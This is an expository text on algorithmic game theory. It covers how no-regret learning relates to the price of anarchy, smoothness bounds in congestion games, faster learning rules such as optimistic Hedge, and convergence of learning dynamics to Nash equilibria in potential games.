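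The results depend on measuring the total cost. Suppose we instead measure the load on the fullest link when $n$ jobs choose among $n$ identical links. With 100 equal jobs, suppose that in each round ten share one link and the other 90 have a link each, and that the jobs rotate through all roles and links. A job's average cost is $0.9\times1+0.1\times10=1.9$. If it always used the same link, it would meet 0.99 other jobs there on average, and its average cost would be 1.99. No job therefore has regret, but the fullest link always carries ten jobs when it could carry one. Blum and colleagues prove that the price of total anarchy for this measure is at least of order $\sqrt n$, whereas the price of anarchy is of order $\log n/\log\log n$.

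### Why no better bound holds for congestion games

Players who repeat the same pure equilibrium forever have no regret, so no-regret play can be as costly as the worst pure equilibrium. The three-player game therefore rules out any factor below 5/2 for affine costs.

Roughgarden shows that this agreement is not a coincidence. For any set of nonnegative cost functions that never fall as load rises, the best smoothness bound equals the worst price of anarchy for pure equilibria. The proof starts from the inequalities that λ and μ must satisfy for each cost function $c$ and each pair of loads,

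$$c(x+1)\,x^*\le\lambda\,c(x^*)\,x^*+\mu\,c(x)\,x .$$

For $c(x)=x$, two of these constraints matter. Loads $x=1$, $x^*=1$ require $\lambda+\mu\ge2$, and loads $x=2$, $x^*=1$ require $\lambda+4\mu\ge3$. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ falls as $\mu$ decreases along the first line and as $\mu$ increases along the second, so its minimum is where the lines cross, at $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$.

We can also use the loads in the two inequalities to build the worst game. Some resources must have one user at the bad equilibrium and others two, and all of them must have one user at the best outcome. These are the $g$ and $h$ resources of the three-player game. For other cost functions, Roughgarden likewise arranges resources in two cycles and gives each player a short and a long strategy.

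Restricting the players' strategies can make the guarantee for pure equilibria better than the guarantee for all no-regret outcomes. If all players choose one link from the same list and costs are affine, pure equilibria cost at most 4/3 times the minimum. The game with six resources is of this type, and its mixed equilibrium, at which players have no regret, costs 3/2 times the minimum.

We can also avoid the factor of 5/2 by comparing no-regret play with the best outcome for twice as many players. Let $A$ be the long-run average total cost of no-regret play in an affine congestion game, and let $B$ be the lowest total cost if every player had an identical twin. If we compare each player's average cost with the cost of switching to each twin's strategy in that best outcome, we get $2A\le\frac53B+\frac13A$, so $A\le B$.

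### When players fall slightly short

Some players may never eliminate their regret. If each player's average cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times what any fixed strategy would have cost, the bound for pure α-approximate equilibria applies with $\alpha=1+\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon<2$, the average total cost in an affine congestion game is then at most $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ times the minimum. In valid utility games, if each player's average utility is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times what any fixed strategy would have given, average welfare is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ of the maximum, or about 47% for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

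These bounds compare the cost with the minimum, but they give little information about how much a small tolerance can make the cost differ from that of an exact equilibrium. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) answers that question for *nonatomic* routing, where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and all exact equilibria have the same total cost. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) showed that no-regret play in these games approaches approximate equilibria.

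Cheng and Jiang give an example in which every trip covers ten stretches in a row. On each stretch, drivers choose between an upper road, whose delay equals the fraction of drivers who use it, and a lower road with a delay of 1. At equilibrium everyone takes the upper road on every stretch, and the trip takes 10. Suppose instead that each driver takes the lower road on exactly one stretch, and that each lower road carries a tenth of the drivers. Every trip then takes $9\times0.9+1=9.1$, while a driver who took only upper roads would need 9. Each driver's route is only about 1% slower than the fastest one, but the trip is 9% shorter than at equilibrium.

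For linear delays, no network allows a larger saving at this tolerance. In the proof, let τ be the fraction by which the equilibrium routes would become faster under the new traffic. The new routes must take longer than the old ones would under that traffic, by at least $\tau^2$ of the equilibrium total. Drivers who tolerate a fraction ε accept an excess of at most $\varepsilon(1-\tau)$ of that total, so $\tau^2\le\varepsilon(1-\tau)$. In the example, ε = 1/90 and τ = 0.1, so both sides equal 0.01 and the net saving is $\tau-\tau^2$, or 9%.

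When ε is small, the total cost can therefore rise or fall by up to about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ if delays are polynomials of degree $d$. Bounds based on the price of anarchy are much looser. For linear delays, they still allow a fall of 25% or a rise of 33% as ε tends to zero. Changes are smaller in *series-parallel* networks, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side. If no route in such a network has more than $h$ roads, the total cost can fall by at most about $h\varepsilon$ and rise by at most ε. In other networks, changes of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ are possible even if no route has more than three roads.

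### How fast the average improves

Many simple learning rules have low regret. *Hedge*, one of the best known, gives each strategy a weight and multiplies it by $e^{-\eta c}$ after a round in which that strategy would have cost $c$. The player then chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights. With $m$ strategies, costs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate $\eta$, the player's total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$. The error term in the extension theorem's bound on average cost is then of order $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

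No rule can improve on this order against an arbitrary adversary, but players in a game face other learners, whose behaviour changes gradually and is partly predictable. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) exploit this in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* with *optimistic* updates, which count the latest round's costs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round's costs. Earlier work had shown that such updates help in two-player zero-sum games, and the paper extended the idea to all finite games.

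Let $w_i^t$ be player $i$'s probabilities in round $t$ and $c_i^t$ the expected costs of its strategies in that round. For optimistic Hedge, Syrgkanis and colleagues prove

$$R_i\le\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t\lVert c_i^t-c_i^{t-1}\rVert_\infty^2-\frac1{4\eta}\sum_t\lVert w_i^t-w_i^{t-1}\rVert_1^2 ,$$

where the first norm is the largest change in any strategy's cost, and the second is the sum of the changes in the probabilities. Regret is low if costs change little from round to round, and the last term lowers the bound further when the player itself changes a lot. Ordinary Hedge lacks such a bound.

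The two sums cancel when we add up all players. Player $i$'s costs change only because others change their probabilities, so the change in cost is at most $\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert w_j^t-w_j^{t-1}\rVert_1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with $k$ players,

$$\sum_i\lVert c_i^t-c_i^{t-1}\rVert_\infty^2\le(k-1)^2\sum_i\lVert w_i^t-w_i^{t-1}\rVert_1^2 .$$

If $\eta=1/(2(k-1))$, the positive terms in the regret bounds add up to no more than the negative ones. What remains is

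$$\sum_iR_i\le2k(k-1)\ln m .$$

This does not grow with the number of rounds, so the error in the average cost is of order $1/T$. Syrgkanis and colleagues show how to modify these rules so that a player's average regret falls at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ even if the other players do not cooperate.

A constant bound on the sum of the players' regrets does not bound each player's regret, because some regrets may be very negative. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that, with a different learning rate, each player's average regret falls at least as fast as $T^{-3/4}$. The rate for individual players determines how quickly play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. According to *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025), it is still open whether the variation bound alone implies the best possible individual rates.

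### Accepting a slightly larger factor

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, found that ordinary Hedge also gives an error of order $1/T$ if we accept a slightly higher multiple of the minimum cost. A rule has *low approximate regret* if for every fixed strategy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{player's total cost}\le\text{total cost of the fixed strategy}+\frac A\varepsilon ,$$

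where $A$ is small. Hedge with learning rate ε satisfies this with $A=\ln m$. The right-hand side contains no $\sqrt T$, because the term $\varepsilon\times$ (player's cost) on the left absorbs it. Many other rules have regret of at most about $\sqrt{LA}$, where $L$ is the player's total cost, and they satisfy the condition too because $\sqrt{LA}\le\varepsilon L+A/\varepsilon$.

If we use this condition in place of low regret in the extension theorem, we get

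$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[C(s^t)]\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\,C(s^*)+\frac{kA}{\varepsilon(1-\mu-\varepsilon)\,T}.$$

The error now grows in proportion to the number of players $k$, and not to its square as with optimistic updates.

To compare the three guarantees, suppose 100 jobs repeatedly choose among 100 identical servers, and each job's cost is the number of jobs on its server. The minimum total cost is 100. A single job's cost can also reach 100, so we divide all costs by 100 before applying the bounds. The table shows how many rounds are enough to guarantee that the average cost is within a given multiple of the minimum. We use $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$, and choose the best ε in the last column.

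| Multiple of the minimum | Hedge, ordinary regret bound | Optimistic Hedge | Hedge, low approximate regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 207,000 | 274,000 | 50,000 |
| 2.6 | 5.2 million | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
| 2.51 | 518 million | 13.7 million | 104 million |

Low approximate regret gives the best guarantee when a loose bound is enough. Optimistic updates are better for bounds close to 2.5, because low approximate regret then requires a very small ε, and its error term contains a factor of 1/ε. These figures are all upper limits, and actual play may improve much sooner.

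The two approaches also need different information. The proof for optimistic updates assumes that each player learns the expected cost of each strategy, given the other players' probabilities. Players rarely know this, and with many players it takes too long to compute. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, players only need to know what each strategy would have cost against the choices the others actually made. The difference matters even with two players and two servers. If both players start by choosing at random, the expected costs are equal and optimistic players never change their probabilities. But their actual costs fluctuate from round to round, and the resulting regret is again of order $1/\sqrt T$.

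Foster and colleagues design a rule for players who see only the cost of the strategy they used. For this rule, $A$ is of order $m\log T$ instead of $\ln m$, so learning takes longer, but the error is still close to order $1/T$.

Foster and colleagues' results also cover populations that change. In each round, every player leaves with some probability, and a newcomer with different strategies and costs replaces it. A single fixed strategy is then a poor benchmark, so they compare each player with a sequence of strategies that changes occasionally. The total number of these changes is added to $k$ in the bound. If each player's benchmark changes once every 10,000 rounds on average, the error stops falling at roughly the level that a fixed population reaches after 10,000 rounds. The benchmarks must come from near-optimal outcomes that change little when one player is replaced, and any gap between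 these outcomes and the true minimum multiplies the bound. A variant of Hedge that adds a little random choice in each round is enough for the bound to hold.

### What a good average can hide

Some rounds can be very bad even when there is a guarantee for the average. For example, the average cost is 2.5 times the minimum if one round in ten costs 16 times the minimum and the others are optimal.

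Low regret also does not stop players from using a *strictly dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that coarse correlated equilibria can include such strategies, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that this happens even in congestion games with linear costs. In these games, some no-regret rules approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ while every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round.

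For example, suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and the cost of each road is its number of users. Each driver can also add a pointless detour that costs 0.1. The drivers always take different roads, swap roads every round and always add the detour, so each has a cost of 1.1 per round. A driver who always took the same road without the detour would share it half of the time and have an average cost of 1.5. Neither driver has any regret, because avoiding each other saves 0.5 on average and the detour adds only 0.1. The total cost is only 1.1 times the minimum, which is well within the smoothness bound, so checking the bound would not reveal the pointless detours.

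Each driver needs a rule that follows this schedule as long as the other driver does. With ordinary Hedge, the weight of each road with the detour, relative to the same road without it, is multiplied by $e^{-0.1\eta}$ every round, so the drivers eventually stop taking the detours.

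## Can a smoothness bound guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium?

A smoothness bound cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in general, however good the bound is. If we add 99 to every payoff in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, each player earns at least 99 and the best possible welfare is at most 200. The new game is therefore (0.99, 0)-smooth, and every equilibrium achieves at least 99% of the best welfare. But the players' gains from switching don't change, so a learning rule that cycled in the original game still cycles.

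*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* similarly points out that shifts in payoffs can change efficiency ratios without affecting learning. It also proves that play can be chaotic even when the players' *swap regret* falls at the best possible rate of $1/T$. Swap regret is stricter than ordinary regret because it also counts what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one strategy with another.

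Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, and adding 99 to the payoffs does not make the problem easier. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that simple learning rules therefore cannot always converge to an equilibrium quickly.

*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2023) gives an exception in which some optimistic learning rules come close to a Nash equilibrium. This happens when smoothness implies that equilibria are fully efficient, meaning that $\lambda/(1+\mu)=1$. If the ratio is almost 1, the same may be true for most players.

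### Running the extension theorem in reverse

The extension theorem starts from low regret and derives high welfare. Anagnostides and Sandholm start from the fact that welfare cannot exceed its maximum, and derive that the players' regrets cannot add up to much less than zero. Let $x^t$ be the players' mixed strategies in round $t$, and let $x^*$ achieve the best welfare $W^*$. If we compare each player with its part of $x^*$, as in the proof of that theorem, smoothness gives

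$$\sum_iR_i\ge\lambda T\,W^*-(1+\mu)\sum_tW(x^t)\ge(\lambda-1-\mu)\,T\,W^*,$$

where the last step uses $W(x^t)\le W^*$. If $\lambda=1+\mu$, the sum of the regrets is never negative.

The upper bound comes from the learning rule, *optimistic gradient descent*. Each player keeps a base point $\hat x_i^t$. To choose a strategy, the player takes a step from the base point in the direction of the last round's payoffs, which serve as a forecast for the current round. After the round, the player moves the base point in the direction of the actual payoffs. If a step leads outside the set of mixed strategies, the player takes the nearest point in the set.

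As with optimistic Hedge, movement lowers the regret bound. Suppose that a change of size $d$ in the players' strategies changes the payoffs of their options by at most $Ld$, and that the learning rate is $\eta=1/(4L)$. Then

$$\sum_iR_i\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}-\frac1{4\eta}\sum_t\Bigl(\lVert x^t-\hat x^t\rVert^2+\lVert x^t-\hat x^{t+1}\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

where $D^2$ adds up, over all players, the squared distance between a player's two most distant strategies.

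Since the left-hand side is nonnegative, the squared movements add up to at most $2D^2$ for any $T$. At least one of the $T$ rounds therefore has a squared movement of at most $2D^2/T$. A player who hardly moves has little to gain from switching, because if another strategy were much better, the player would have moved further towards it. So in the round with this small movement, every player is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of a best response. The players therefore reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

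In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, $L=1$ and $D^2=4$. With Anagnostides and Sandholm's constants, the sum of the squares of the two players' possible gains from changing strategy is at most $1{,}056/T$ in at least one of the first $T$ rounds, so play comes within 0.1 of equilibrium in at most 105,600 rounds. Ordinary gradient descent can cycle in such games, although its average regret tends to zero.

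### Constant-sum games and the Minty property

In matching pennies the payoffs always add up to 1, so every outcome is equally efficient and the price of anarchy is trivially 1. Smoothness still requires something. In a game with constant welfare $V$, the condition with $\lambda=1+\mu$ becomes

$$\sum_i\Pi_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\ge V\quad\text{for every }x .$$

With two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem provides such an $x^*$. Each player has a strategy that guarantees it a certain payoff, and the two guarantees add up to $V$. In matching pennies, a player who tosses its coin has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the other player does. This $x^*$ is mixed, which Anagnostides and Sandholm's version of smoothness allows, and their version requires the inequality for only one best $x^*$.

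In constant-sum games, this inequality is the same as the *Minty property*, a condition used in optimisation since the 1960s. The property can fail with three players. We can turn any two-player game into a constant-sum game by adding a third player who has no choices and receives a fixed total minus the other two payoffs. The price of anarchy is then 1, but finding an equilibrium is as hard as in the original game. Anagnostides and Sandholm simulated such a game, based on Shapley's three-strategy game, in which the payoffs sum to 3. In every round of optimistic gradient descent, some player could gain at least 0.1875 by changing strategy.

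This game also shows why λ and μ must stay bounded. If players 1 and 2 each choose uniformly at random, each has an expected payoff of 4/3 whatever the other does, and the third player never gets less than 0. The total is at least 8/3, or 8/9 of the welfare, so the game is $(\mu+8/9,\mu)$-smooth for every $\mu\ge0$. With $\mu=99$ the ratio is 99.9%. But $\lambda-1-\mu$ is $-1/9$ for every μ, so the regrets can add up to $-1/3$ per round and the proof does not apply.

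Anagnostides and Sandholm had asked whether the running time can grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$ when smoothness guarantees full efficiency ($\lambda=1+\mu$). Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025) gave such an algorithm in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*. It works whenever the Minty property holds, which $\lambda=1+\mu$ implies. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every possible $x^*$ and tests its centre. If the centre is not close to an equilibrium, the algorithm takes a gradient step from it and uses the payoffs at the new point to cut away part of the ellipsoid. Without the gradient step, the cut may pass too close to $x^*$ and the method can fail.

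This method is run centrally rather than by independent players. Deciding whether a game has the Minty property is coNP-complete, but the method can be run without knowing the answer. In two-player games, it always finds either a Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium in which any player who switched to a fixed strategy would be strictly worse off.

### Almost full efficiency in large games

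Now suppose that $\rho=\lambda/(1+\mu)$ is slightly below 1. The regrets can then add up to a negative number that grows with $T$, so the players may never stop moving. For bounded μ, Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that after on the order of $kL/(W^*(1-\rho))$ rounds, there has been a round in which the players' possible gains $g_1,\dots,g_k$ satisfy

$$\sum_ig_i^2=O\bigl(L\,W^*(1-\rho)\bigr).$$

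Adding a constant to the payoffs does not improve this guarantee. In the example at the start of this section, adding 99 raises ρ to 0.99 but also raises $W^*$ to as much as 200, so $W^*(1-\rho)$ can still be 2. Adding 999 gives the same product.

The result is most useful for sequences of games in which the number of players $k$ grows. If payoffs are bounded, $W^*$ grows at most in proportion to $k$. $L$ stays bounded in several common types of game, such as those where each player interacts with only a few others, or where a player's payoff is an average over two-player games with everyone else. The average of the $g_i^2$ is then at most of order $1-\rho$, so it tends to zero whenever $\rho$ tends to 1, however slowly. In other games $L$ may grow in proportion to $k$, and then the bound tends to zero only if $1-\rho$ shrinks faster than $1/k$.

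A few players can still have large gains when the average is small. Play reaches an *(ε, δ)-weak Nash equilibrium*, in which at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the players cannot gain more than ε. For example, if 10,000 players have an average $g_i^2$ of 0.0001, at most 1% of them can gain more than 0.1, but one player might be able to gain 1. To ensure that nobody can gain much, $L\,W^*(1-\rho)$ itself must tend to zero. When $L$ is bounded and $W^*$ grows in proportion to $k$, $1-\rho$ must again shrink faster than $1/k$.

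Feldman and colleagues showed in 2016 that $1-\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ in a broad class of auctions, if each buyer stays away with some constant probability. With bounded $L$, this rate would make both ε and δ of order $k^{-1/6}$, or roughly 0.1 for a million players. However, the theorem does not cover these auctions directly, because it assumes that a player's payoff is linear in their own strategy. Restricting bids to a finite list would fix this, but could make the computation too slow.

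Another example is games in which no player can change anyone else's payoff by more than order $1/k$. If some $x^*$ nearly satisfies the Minty property, all but a constant number of players are close to a best response after on the order of $k$ rounds. Small influence alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the players are split into two equal groups, and each player plays Shapley's game against the average strategy of the other group. If all members of a group start with the same strategy, the two groups behave exactly like two players and can cycle in the same way.

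The players do not need to know λ or μ. With slightly weaker constants, the guarantee holds for most rounds, so they can stop at a random round. Alternatively, a coordinator can ask each player after every round whether it could still gain more than ε.

### When the ratio is well below 1

Anagnostides and Sandholm also give a smooth game in which optimistic gradient descent does not converge. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

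| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| **3** | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| **4** | 0.6, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4 |

The best outcome is row 3 and column A, with a welfare of 1.6. Row 3 always gives player 1 a payoff of at least 0.2, which is an eighth of 1.6, so the game is (0.125, 0)-smooth. The resulting lower bound on the summed regrets is $-1.4$ per round, which is too low to reveal much about movement. No other values of λ and μ can bring the ratio to 1, because the two switches from row 4 and column B would need payoffs totaling at least the current welfare of 0.9, and they give only 0.2 and 0. In the simulation, one of the players could always gain at least 0.046.

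If the players never come close to an equilibrium, however, their summed regrets become very negative, and smoothness then implies that average welfare exceeds $\rho W^*$. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* restates the related result that optimistic learning with small steps reaches either an ε-Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium in which committing to a fixed strategy would make players worse off by a definite amount.

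Anagnostides and Sandholm obtain a welfare guarantee with *clairvoyant gradient descent*, in which players respond to the strategies they are all about to choose and not to those of the last round. They find these strategies by repeated approximation. Play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of $1/T$. If some player could gain more than ε in every round, average welfare after enough rounds is at least

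$$\rho\,W^*+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{16(1+\mu)LD^2}.$$

Otherwise, the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in some round, and that equilibrium may also be better than the smoothness bound. The guaranteed improvement is small, about 0.00016 with ε = 0.1, μ = 0 and the values of $L$ and $D$ from matching pennies.

Properties other than smoothness, such as a potential or the stability of the equilibrium, can also make play converge. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* proves that if a unique mixed equilibrium is locally uniformly stable, smoothed best-response dynamics with averaging approach it at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

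### How hard is it to reach better welfare?

No efficient learning rule can guarantee much more welfare than the worst coarse correlated equilibrium in every game. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) prove that, for games with many players and a short description, it is NP-hard to compute any coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one.

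For example, suppose it is hard to tell whether any outcome of a ten-player game has a welfare of at least 100. We can modify the game so that the players share welfare equally and each has an outside option. A player who takes this option alone gets 10, and if several players take it, they get 2 each. Whenever anyone takes it, the remaining players get nothing. If everyone takes it, play is at an equilibrium with a welfare of 20. If the original game has an outcome worth at least 100, the best such outcome is also an equilibrium, because each player gets at least 10 and nobody gains by leaving. If it has none, each player does better by taking the outside option whatever the others do, so the bad equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. An algorithm that finds a better equilibrium whenever one exists would therefore determine whether the original game has an outcome worth at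 least 100.

In two-player games, linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, but learning may still need many rounds to reach it. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) note in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that players randomise independently in each round, so $T$ rounds produce an average of $T$ independent pairs of mixed strategies. If each player has $n$ strategies, $n$ such pairs are enough to represent any joint distribution. For any constant $c>0$, however, it is NP-hard to find $n^{1-c}$ pairs whose average is very close to a coarse correlated equilibrium and has nearly the best welfare possible with that many pairs. Players with limited computing power therefore need roughly $n$ rounds in the worst case, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully, because the obstacle is computational.

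This kind of hardness can also help guarantee convergence. Suppose that, in some class of smooth games, it is NP-hard to find strategies with welfare noticeably above $\rho W^*$. If optimistic gradient descent runs in polynomial time, it cannot find such strategies either, unless P = NP. The sum of the players' regrets then cannot be much less than zero, so the argument for full efficiency applies again and some round is close to a Nash equilibrium, even if ρ is far below 1. Anagnostides and Sandholm cite some combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for bundles of goods, as a setting where smoothness bounds match the limits of polynomial-time algorithms.

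## How fast do learning rules reach Nash equilibrium in potential games?

Learning rules differ widely in how fast they reach Nash equilibrium in potential games. Projected gradient ascent comes within ε of an equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplicative weights, whose regret guarantee is just as good, can take exponentially many rounds even with two players. Most of the slow rules share the weakness of giving old payoffs as much weight as new ones.

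In this section players maximize payoffs, so improving moves raise the potential $\Phi$, whose highest and lowest values differ by $\Delta$. If players take turns and switch to a best response only when they gain more than $\varepsilon$, each move raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon$, so play stops at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after fewer than $\Delta/\varepsilon$ moves. (The exponentially long paths of earlier sections consist mostly of moves whose gains are tiny compared with $\Delta$.) But as Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, players who follow this rule must coordinate their turns and know the load on every resource, and they have no guarantee about their own costs. Learning rules avoid some or all of these drawbacks.

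### Why low regret is not enough

In the game with six resources, players who cycle through the even and odd outcomes have no regret, but in every round some player could cut its cost from 2 to 1 by moving. Play therefore never reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1, even though this is a congestion game and has a potential.

Low regret would be enough if the potential $\Phi$ were a concave function of all the players' probabilities together, because the average value of $\Phi$ would approach its maximum. But $\Phi$ is usually not jointly concave, although it is linear in each player's own probabilities. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The potential is 1 when both choose A or both choose B, but only 1/2 at the midpoint between these, where both toss a coin.

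*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that zero regret doesn't guarantee being near a stationary point when the function isn't concave. In its example, a single variable cycles through 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, where the function to be maximised has slopes 2, −1, −2 and 1. Regret scores each position by multiplying it by the current slope, then compares the total with that of the best fixed position. The slopes add up to zero, so any fixed position scores zero over a cycle. The variable also scores zero (1.2 − 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.3), so its regret is zero. Yet it is always far from a stationary point, because the slope is always at least 1 in size.

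Small slopes, on the other hand, do guarantee an approximate equilibrium. When a player shifts a little probability from one strategy to another, the potential changes by exactly as much as the player's expected payoff. Up to a constant that makes no difference, the slopes of $\Phi$ in player $i$'s probabilities are therefore the expected payoffs of $i$'s strategies. If $g_i(x)$ is the most that player $i$ could gain by changing strategy alone, then

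$$\max_{x'}\,\langle\nabla\Phi(x),x'-x\rangle=\sum_i g_i(x),$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of products of corresponding entries. If the left-hand side is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε. The point need not be a maximum of the potential. In the matching game, two players who toss coins are at a stationary point and at an equilibrium, although both would be better off if they agreed on A.

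### Projected gradient ascent

In *projected gradient ascent*, every player moves its probabilities a short way in the direction of its payoffs:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x_i^t+\eta\,u_i^t\bigr).$$

Here $u_i^t$ is the vector of expected payoffs for player $i$'s strategies against the other players' current probabilities, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ maps a point to the nearest probability distribution. The potential of a finite game is a polynomial in the players' probabilities, so its gradient is Lipschitz. Let $L$ be the gradient's Lipschitz constant, and suppose $\eta\le1/L$.

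Write $d^t=x^{t+1}-x^t$ for the movement in round $t$. The nearest-point rule implies that $\langle\nabla\Phi(x^t),d^t\rangle\ge\lVert d^t\rVert^2/\eta$. Since the gradient changes at rate at most $L$, the potential can fall short of its straight-line forecast by at most $\frac L2\lVert d^t\rVert^2$. Therefore

$$\Phi(x^{t+1})-\Phi(x^t)\ge\Bigl(\frac1\eta-\frac L2\Bigr)\lVert d^t\rVert^2\ge\frac1{2\eta}\lVert d^t\rVert^2 .$$

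The potential can rise by at most $\Delta$ in total, so the squared movements sum to at most $2\eta\Delta$. At least one of the first $T$ rounds therefore has a squared movement of at most $2\eta\Delta/T$.

As with optimistic gradient descent, a player who hardly moves has little to gain. Here player $i$'s possible gain is at most $(\sqrt2/\eta+B)\lVert d_i^t\rVert$, where $B$ bounds the length of the payoff vector and $\sqrt2$ is the greatest distance between two strategies. In some round, then, nobody can gain more than

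$$\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt2}\eta+B\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2\eta\Delta}T},$$

and the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

In the matching game, $L$, $B$ and $\Delta$ all equal 1, so with η = 1 the bound implies that at least one of the first 1,166 rounds is within 0.1 of equilibrium. Play can get there much faster. If both players start by choosing A with probability 0.6, that probability rises to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, so they reach the pure equilibrium in three rounds. A general bound that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is unlikely, because computing an equilibrium of a potential game to exponentially high precision is probably intractable.

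### Multiplicative weights

*Multiplicative weights* is Hedge stated for payoffs, so each round multiplies the weight of strategy $a$ by $e^{\eta u_i^t[a]}$. In *Multiplicative updates outperform generic no-regret learning in congestion games* (2009), Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos showed that some no-regret play never approaches a Nash equilibrium in a potential game, but that multiplicative weights converges to Nash equilibria in almost every potential game. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), recounts these results and adds that the proof needs equilibria to be isolated points, as they are in almost every potential game. Because of the gap between multiplicative weights and generic no-regret learning, *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) looked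 for other specific no-regret rules that outperform the general guarantee. The step size $\eta$ must be small because large steps can lead to cycles or chaos, which *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) studies.

Convergence in the limit does not give a rate, and the proof for gradient ascent does not carry over to multiplicative weights. That proof uses the fact that when players' strategies barely move, no player can gain much by deviating, which can be false under multiplicative weights. Suppose a strategy has probability one in a million but earns 0.1 more per round than the only alternative. With η = 0.1, each round multiplies its odds by $e^{0.01}$, so it takes 1,382 rounds to reach even odds. For most of that time the player's probabilities barely change, although the player could gain almost 0.1 per round by switching to the better strategy.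 Starting from one in a trillion would take twice as long.

A strategy's probability becomes this small when the strategy has done badly for a long time. If η is constant and the player starts with equal probabilities, each strategy's probability is proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{(its total payoff so far)}}$. A strategy whose total payoff has fallen 1,000 behind must therefore make up nearly all of that deficit before the player uses it often.

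### Follow the regularised leader

The same dependence on totals defines a larger family of rules. In *follow the regularised leader*, the player chooses

$$x_i^{t+1}=\arg\max_x\Bigl\{\Bigl\langle x,\sum_{\tau\le t}u_i^\tau\Bigr\rangle-\frac1\eta h(x)\Bigr\},$$

where the *regulariser* $h$ is a convex function that is lowest when the player spreads its probability evenly. If $h$ is the negative entropy $\sum_a x[a]\ln x[a]$, the rule is multiplicative weights. If $h$ is half the squared length of $x$, the player adds up all past payoffs, multiplies the total by η and takes the nearest distribution.

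Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if $\eta\le1/L$, the potential never falls under these rules, even when all players update at once. As with gradient ascent, it rises by at least $\frac1{2\eta}\lVert x^{t+1}-x^t\rVert^2$ per round, so within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the players make a move smaller than ε. If their strategies converge to a single point, that point is a Nash equilibrium, because the average of past payoffs then converges to the current payoffs.

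However, the players may stay almost still for a very long time at a point far from any equilibrium. Suppose the regulariser is based on squared length, η = 1, and a player's two strategies earned 1 and 0 in each of the last 100 rounds but earn 0 and 1 from now on. The player keeps using only the first strategy until its lead in total payoff falls below 1, which takes 100 rounds, and loses 1 in each of them. Projected gradient ascent with the same step size would put probability 1/2 on the better strategy after one round and 1 after two. Both rules respond identically to the first of those 100 rounds, but the projection in gradient ascent discards any lead beyond what it takes to make the strategy certain.

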